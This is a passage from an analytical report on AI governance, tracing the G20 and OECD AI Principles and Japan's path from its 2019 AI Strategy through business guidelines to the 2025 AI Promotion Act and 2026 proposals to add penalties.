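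The OECD argued that soft law had worked before. Its privacy guidelines were not binding either, yet they underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The G20 also extended the principles to large countries outside the OECD, including India and Indonesia. Perset showed the Forum a map of the principles' reach but admitted that Africa had hardly been involved.

Both sides have a point. The text is too bland to settle a dispute over a particular AI system, but it can still give governments that distrust one another a list to start from, as long as they keep using it.

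### Reaffirmations and scores

G20 meetings continued to support the principles for some years after Osaka. In July 2020, under Saudi Arabia's chairmanship, the digital ministers reaffirmed their support and collected examples of national policies that advanced the principles, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. In Rome in 2021, the leaders went further than they had in Osaka and promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles", with attention to small firms. They reaffirmed the principles in New Delhi in 2023. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) traces this history summit by summit but omits 2022.

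The leaders reaffirmed the principles again in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). The United States had tried to stop the whole declaration, but those present adopted it anyway, according to The Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025). The latest reaffirmation therefore lacked the support of the country with the most advanced AI companies.

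The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto tries to measure whether members keep their promises. Its *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022), produced jointly with an institute in Moscow, graded members on the Rome pledge. A member earned +1 for strong action, such as spending or new law, in all five areas of Section 2, provided that some of it was aimed at small firms. Strong action in only some areas earned 0, and no strong action earned −1. Ten members got +1, among them China, Japan and the United States. Nine got 0, including Canada and Germany, and South Africa got −1. The average was +0.45, or 73% on the group's percentage scale.

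The figure is less informative than it looks because Dawe and colleagues graded the recommendations, which ministers had only noted, and not the five principles. A government could therefore get full marks even if its AI systems violated human rights. They also did not test whether the principles had any effect. Argentina got full marks partly for grants to technology companies and 950 million pesos for regional technology hubs, spending it might well have made without the principles.

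The score for New Delhi was 100%, but for a much easier pledge, which was to promote international cooperation and further discussion of how to govern AI. The actions that Raina and Batra credited to Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility and a United Nations resolution that every member state had accepted.

### The OECD revises its text

The OECD committed itself to reviewing its text and has changed it twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The new one also covers systems with implicit objectives and adds "content" to the list of outputs, which makes it clear that generative AI such as chatbots is included. In May 2024 the Council revised the principles themselves, after an OECD report found that they were a useful reference for national policy but needed updating. The favourable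 finding deserves some caution because the OECD was assessing its own work.

The G20 does not appear to have revised its annex to match, and the two texts now differ in substance:

| Subject | G20 AI Principles, 2019 | OECD Recommendation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that may cause undue harm or misbehave | no provision for stopping them | people can override, repair or safely decommission them |
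| Human role | "human determination" as an example of a safeguard | human agency and oversight, including against misuse |
| Explanations | help those affected to understand the outcome | plain information for those affected, "where feasible and useful" |
| False information | nothing | AI actors address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting free expression |

The first row matters most for safety. The OECD's 2024 revision includes a fairly soft form of MIC's earlier idea of controllability, which was missing from both the Social Principles and the 2019 OECD text. The mechanisms need only be in place "as appropriate", and nobody has to shut a system down once control is lost, which the civil society guidelines had required. The older G20 text is arguably more demanding on explanations, because the OECD has since added the words about feasibility.

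Some of the changes may reach the G20 indirectly. Raina and Batra used the OECD's new definition of an AI system to interpret the New Delhi pledge, because the G20 had none of its own.

### Smaller groups, and the American presidency

Japan pursued its next initiative, the Hiroshima AI Process, through the G7, which it chaired in 2023. The group agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates both to October 2023. A wider Friends Group, including Argentina, followed in May 2024. The United States and China both accepted the G20 text in 2019, but neither signed a later declaration on AI, the Paris Call of November 2026.

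The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. By July it had removed much of the substance from the agenda and saw the leaders' summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). AI stayed on the programme, however, and a two-day meeting opened in North Carolina on 1 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create any new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

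This does not put the United States at odds with the 2019 principles, which set up no institution. It helped to negotiate them while opposing any treaty. The principles are more likely to fade because leaders stop mentioning them than because anyone rejects them. The summit is due on 14 and 15 December at a Trump family resort near Miami. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026), a local report, named AI as a possible major topic. In early December it was still unclear whether the leaders would reaffirm the principles at the summit.

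## AI Strategy 2019 and Japan's path from principles to law

On 11 June 2019, two days after the G20 ministers' meeting in Tsukuba ended, the Japanese ministers who had adopted the Social Principles in March agreed on a national AI strategy. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) is much more specific than the principles. Most of its 70 or so pages list tasks for ministries, each with a deadline.

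The ministers started from an unflattering view of their own country. They wrote that "it is hard to argue that Japan possesses adequate competitiveness" in AI, and that it had fallen behind as companies from the United States and China fought for supremacy. They took some comfort from the view that the decisive contest was still to come. They set four objectives:

- people: develop the workforce best suited to the AI era, relative to population, and attract talent from abroad
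- industry: lead the world in applying AI to "real-world" industries
- inclusion: develop technology for a "sustainable society that incorporates diversity"
- international networks: take the lead in connecting research, education and social infrastructure across countries

The third objective joins two of the three values in the Social Principles, and the council adopted all three as the strategy's own.

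### A bet on the physical world

The council defined real-world industries as those that create value only through contact with people, nature or machines, such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing equipment. It left online shopping and social media for later study. American and Chinese companies dominated internet business, but Japanese companies were still strong in physical industries, where nobody had yet systematically collected most of the data. The ministers also saw a danger that, if the profits moved to software platforms, Japanese machines could become mere terminals for other companies' services.

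AI Strategy 2019 set five priority areas: health and long-term care, farming, disaster resilience, transport and logistics, and smart cities in the regions. Japan was ageing early and running short of carers, farmers and people to maintain its bridges and roads, so it needed the technology at home and might later sell it abroad. Some goals were precise. For example, almost all commercial farmers were to use data in their work by 2025.

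The economic goal was very ambitious. An hour of work in Japan produced $47.50 in 2017, against $72 in the United States. The council calculated that Japan would need productivity growth of more than 6% a year to catch up in about ten years. Ten years of 6% growth would raise Japan's figure to about $85, enough to catch up only if American productivity grew by no more than about 1.7% a year.

It is not clear that the strategy has worked in the sectors Japan put first. By October 2026, only 8.9% of the medical, care and welfare sector and 12.4% of logistics and transport had adopted generative AI, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's report on a government panel, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). These figures are low for priority sectors, but they leave out older kinds of AI, such as image diagnosis and crop sensors, so they do not prove that the strategy failed.

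The government has kept to the same idea. In July 2026 Sanae Takaichi, by then prime minister, promised public and private investment in "physical AI" (AI that runs robots and other machines), according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). Japan now aims to rank third in AI, judging by the headline *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

### Training a quarter of the workforce

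The council wanted everyone to learn the basics of mathematics, data science and AI, as earlier generations had learned reading, writing and the abacus. This was the education principle of the Social Principles with numbers attached. The council aimed to reach these yearly totals by 2025:

| Group | People a year | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| High school graduates with basic literacy | about 1 million | all graduates |
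| University and technical college students with introductory skills | about 500,000 | all graduates |
| Students who can apply AI in their own field | about 250,000 | 160,000 in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, plus 30% of 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences |
| Experts | about 2,000 | some 6,000 large companies |
| Top-class experts, among the 2,000 | about 100 | some 500 industries |
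| Workers offered retraining | about 1 million | a quarter of the workforce in ten years |

The council based its retraining target on Japan's workforce of roughly 60 million. It wanted a quarter of them, 15 million, to have basic knowledge of data science and AI within ten years. Universities and technical colleges produce 500,000 graduates a year, so about 5 million people would enter the workforce already trained. The remaining 10 million would be existing workers, who would need to be retrained at a rate of 1 million a year.

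The sum works only if all of those graduates learn the basics, because any who don't would add to the number of workers who need retraining. It also leaves out the trained workers who would retire during the ten years. The council promised a million workers only the "opportunity" to learn, which a government could provide even if no one finished a course.

It is hard to tell how many of these targets Japan met. The Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* (April 2022) said that schools and company training were changing greatly and that "their goals are being achieved". It gave no figures for this, and in the next paragraph it acknowledged that the effects on human resources, among other areas, "have not yet been fully realized".

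Information I, a high school subject that includes programming and data, became compulsory for new students in April 2022. Under the 2019 strategy, the education ministry had to investigate adding the subject to the national university entrance examination, and it was added in January 2025. Nearly every high school student is now taught the basics, though not all of them have necessarily learned them.

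### One page on ethics

The ethics chapter is one page long, and its only objective is to spread the Social Principles and set up international collaboration. Ministries were to put the seven principles into effect by fiscal 2020 and establish a multilateral framework by fiscal 2021. The framework would also help prevent "ethics dumping", in which researchers do unethical work in countries with loose rules.

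Elsewhere in the strategy, the council wrote that companies needed to "comply with" the Social Principles. This is firmer than the principles, in which companies are asked to write their own rules, but the council attached no check or penalty to it. The Cabinet Office had left IBM Japan's questions about enforcement to the strategy, but the ethics chapter does not answer them.

The ministers planned more under research, where they treated trust as an engineering problem. They set four goals for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026:

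- privacy: technology that protects personal data while letting it circulate
- bias: theories and techniques that eliminate broad biases from data, algorithms and operations
- explanation: a theoretical account of how deep learning works, and tools that make an AI system's judgements easy to understand
- quality: methods for defining what an AI system is for and evaluating how well it works within that scope

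The council argued that this research would reflect the Social Principles and give Japanese products an advantage. But the deadlines were unrealistic. By March 2026, nobody had a full theory of deep learning or a general way to remove bias.

The council's forecasts for language, by contrast, were too late. It expected systems that answer questions from large amounts of text by fiscal 2030, but chatbots were doing this by the end of 2022. It expected accurate recognition of everyday conversation, using context and knowledge of the world, by fiscal 2035.

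### The turn to crisis

The pandemic led the government to add an objective on imminent crises in June 2021. This became "Strategic Objective 0" in the 2022 strategy, which aimed to protect lives and property in pandemics and large disasters. The four objectives and three values of 2019 stayed, but they now came after it in the text.

In the 2022 strategy, the ministers were even blunter than in 2019, writing that the pandemic had revealed an "unbelievable delay" in Japan's digitisation. Many of the problems, they wrote, came "before AI", such as offices that still passed information on paper. This delay undermines the 2019 plan's assumption that hospitals and local governments could soon supply AI systems with data. The 2022 strategy also called for "Responsible AI", on the grounds that a country that relies on AI in emergencies needs systems that are fair, transparent and hard to attack.

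### Guidelines for companies

Neither strategy gave companies day-to-day guidance. In July 2021 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published governance guidelines to help companies apply the Social Principles. METI took its goals from the principles and added a management routine in which a company analyses the risks of its AI, sets goals, builds a system to manage the risks, evaluates the results and repeats the process.

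A METI expert group also argued that Japan did not yet need a general law on AI, because it feared that binding rules for all AI systems would hold back innovation. If a particular use was dangerous, the ministry in charge of that industry knew the field and could act under existing law. The group preferred to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them.

In April 2024 METI and MIC merged their separate guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business. Six of the ten common principles in the guidelines keep their headings from the Social Principles. The ministries made three more by splitting the remaining Social Principle, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and added one new heading, safety.

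The ministries have revised the guidelines several times. Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, was the first to cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and physical AI, according to the consultancy Timewell. Timewell counted 42 pages of main text and 185 of annexes, which a small company might struggle to find time to read, though the guidelines are voluntary. Since August 2026 an expert group has been reviewing the section on risks. The guidelines ask companies to be transparent, but the organisers withheld the explanatory papers for all three of the group's meetings, as 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026) pointed out.

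### The argument for a law without penalties

By 2024 the government was reconsidering whether guidelines were enough. A study group under its AI Strategy Council met seven times and reported in February 2025. Its report, the council's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), cited an international survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries. In the same survey, 77% thought AI needed regulation.

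The public was also paying far more attention than in 2019, when 18 individuals and organisations commented on the Social Principles. The draft interim report drew 4,557 comments from 1,868 individuals and 38 organisations, according to the Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). The organisations included newspaper publishers, animators and consumer advisers.

The study group compared three options. The state can enforce a law with penalties, but such a law takes time to define and may hold back the industry it covers. Guidelines can change quickly and do less damage to innovation, but they depend on companies' goodwill. The third option is a law that sets duties without penalties, which the group thought would influence companies to some extent.

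It also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule could make them more cautious than the rule required. This is plausible, but it also suggests that a modest, clear rule would work unusually well in Japan. Another survey in the group's report, from 2023, found that fewer companies in Japan than in the United States were taking measures to govern AI risks. The survey predates the AI Guidelines for Business, so it doesn't show that the guidelines failed, but it does cast doubt on the idea that companies were already doing enough.

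The government advisory group's main reason for restraint was that existing law already covered most harms. It listed actual cases: a pornographic video with a celebrity's face (defamation and copyright), a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud that used an AI-generated woman. In a table, it matched each risk to the laws that applied, but it entered "none" for the risk that humans might lose control of an AI as capable as themselves. The Social Principles had dropped controllability six years earlier.

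### The AI Promotion Act

The cabinet submitted a bill on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and parliament passed it on 28 May. The law took full effect on 1 September. A Cabinet Office briefing, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were uneasy about it. The 2019 strategy also started from the view that Japan was behind in AI.

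The law, the AI Promotion Act for short, is mostly about what the government must do. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), sets out these main duties:

- the government makes a basic plan for AI, under a headquarters that the prime minister chairs and all ministers join
- it issues guidelines in line with international norms
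- it studies cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice
- companies try to make active use of AI, and "must cooperate" with the government's measures
- citizens try to understand AI better

A company that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty under the Act.

The Act keeps the Social Principles' concern with education, innovation and transparency, but not their moral vocabulary. The words "dignity", "fairness" and "human-centric" do not appear in the English version. The Act also adds a headquarters, a plan, and a legal basis for asking companies questions. Its guidelines must follow "international norms" rather than the Social Principles. Japan helped to write those norms, so the guidelines will probably still reflect some of its ideas from 2019.

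The new headquarters first met on 12 September 2025 and discussed risks including sexual deepfakes and the use of AI in employment, as Sakamaki reported in *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act* (2025). On 23 December the cabinet approved the first basic plan. According to Timewell, it included more than ¥1 trillion of investment, generative AI for 100,000 public servants, and an expansion to 200 staff of the AI Safety Institute, the government's body for evaluating AI systems. The 2019 strategy also covered research, skills and industry, but Japan had no AI law or AI Safety Institute at the time.

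### Harms without a remedy

The case against this approach is that it offers limited help to people such as a job applicant whom an AI system ranks too low. The study group named unfair AI hiring as a risk and listed laws that might apply, including those on employment, personal data and disability discrimination, so she has some protection. But the AI Promotion Act does not require the employer to tell her that it used AI, explain the ranking or have a person review it. If the government heard of the case, it could investigate and advise the employer, but this would not get her the job or compensation. She could try to sue under existing law, but she would first have to find out what had happened.

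Existing law works fairly well against someone who deliberately makes a fake video, because the victim can usually see the harm, but less well when an ordinary company uses a flawed system that the people affected can't see. A broad law written in 2019 would have missed generative AI, as defenders of the light approach rightly say, but a duty to tell people about automated decisions would not have depended on the technology. The G20 text that Japan negotiated in 2019 already included a non-binding version of that duty.

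### Penalties after all

The government began to revise its position within a year of the Act coming fully into force. In June 2026 it published a draft second basic plan, only six months after the first. It was worried about cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026). A business federation complained that it had less than a week to comment (Japan Association of New Economy, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見*, 2026), compared with a month for the Social Principles. The same month, Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues (2026), who sit on the government's council for regulatory reform, advised the government in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* to modernise its rules for AI rather than simply loosen them, and to add or strengthen rules where the risks required it.

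On 10 July Takaichi promised a review of the AI Promotion Act, and a working group began it on 28 October. Some members thought voluntary information-gathering under the Act was only partly effective, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Others warned against treating every problem as one for AI law, and said companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them.

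The group's outline of 18 November contained the best evidence so far on whether companies cooperate voluntarily. Some had not cooperated with government inquiries under the Act, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). They faced no consequences, although cooperation was the Act's main demand on companies. The outline does not name or count them, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

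The working group proposed requiring providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information and order a provider to act. Companies would face penalties only for defying the government, not directly for neglecting safety. The rules would also cover foreign companies whose services are fairly widely used in Japan, which matters because foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used there.

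Companies that gave evidence disagreed. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google advised against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before a product's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign rivals.

On 27 November the government's panel outlined a bill that would also require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Japan passed a light law first, as Takehiro Ohya had urged in 2018. The narrow rules it is now considering deal with cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. The last revives some of the concern about control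 that MIC raised in 2016.

In early December 2026, the government had not yet decided how capable a model must be to fall under the rules, or how large the penalties would be. The working group had already rejected a law covering AI risks in general, so even if the bill passes, the job applicant will still depend on the guidelines and on laws that predate employers' use of AI to choose between candidates.
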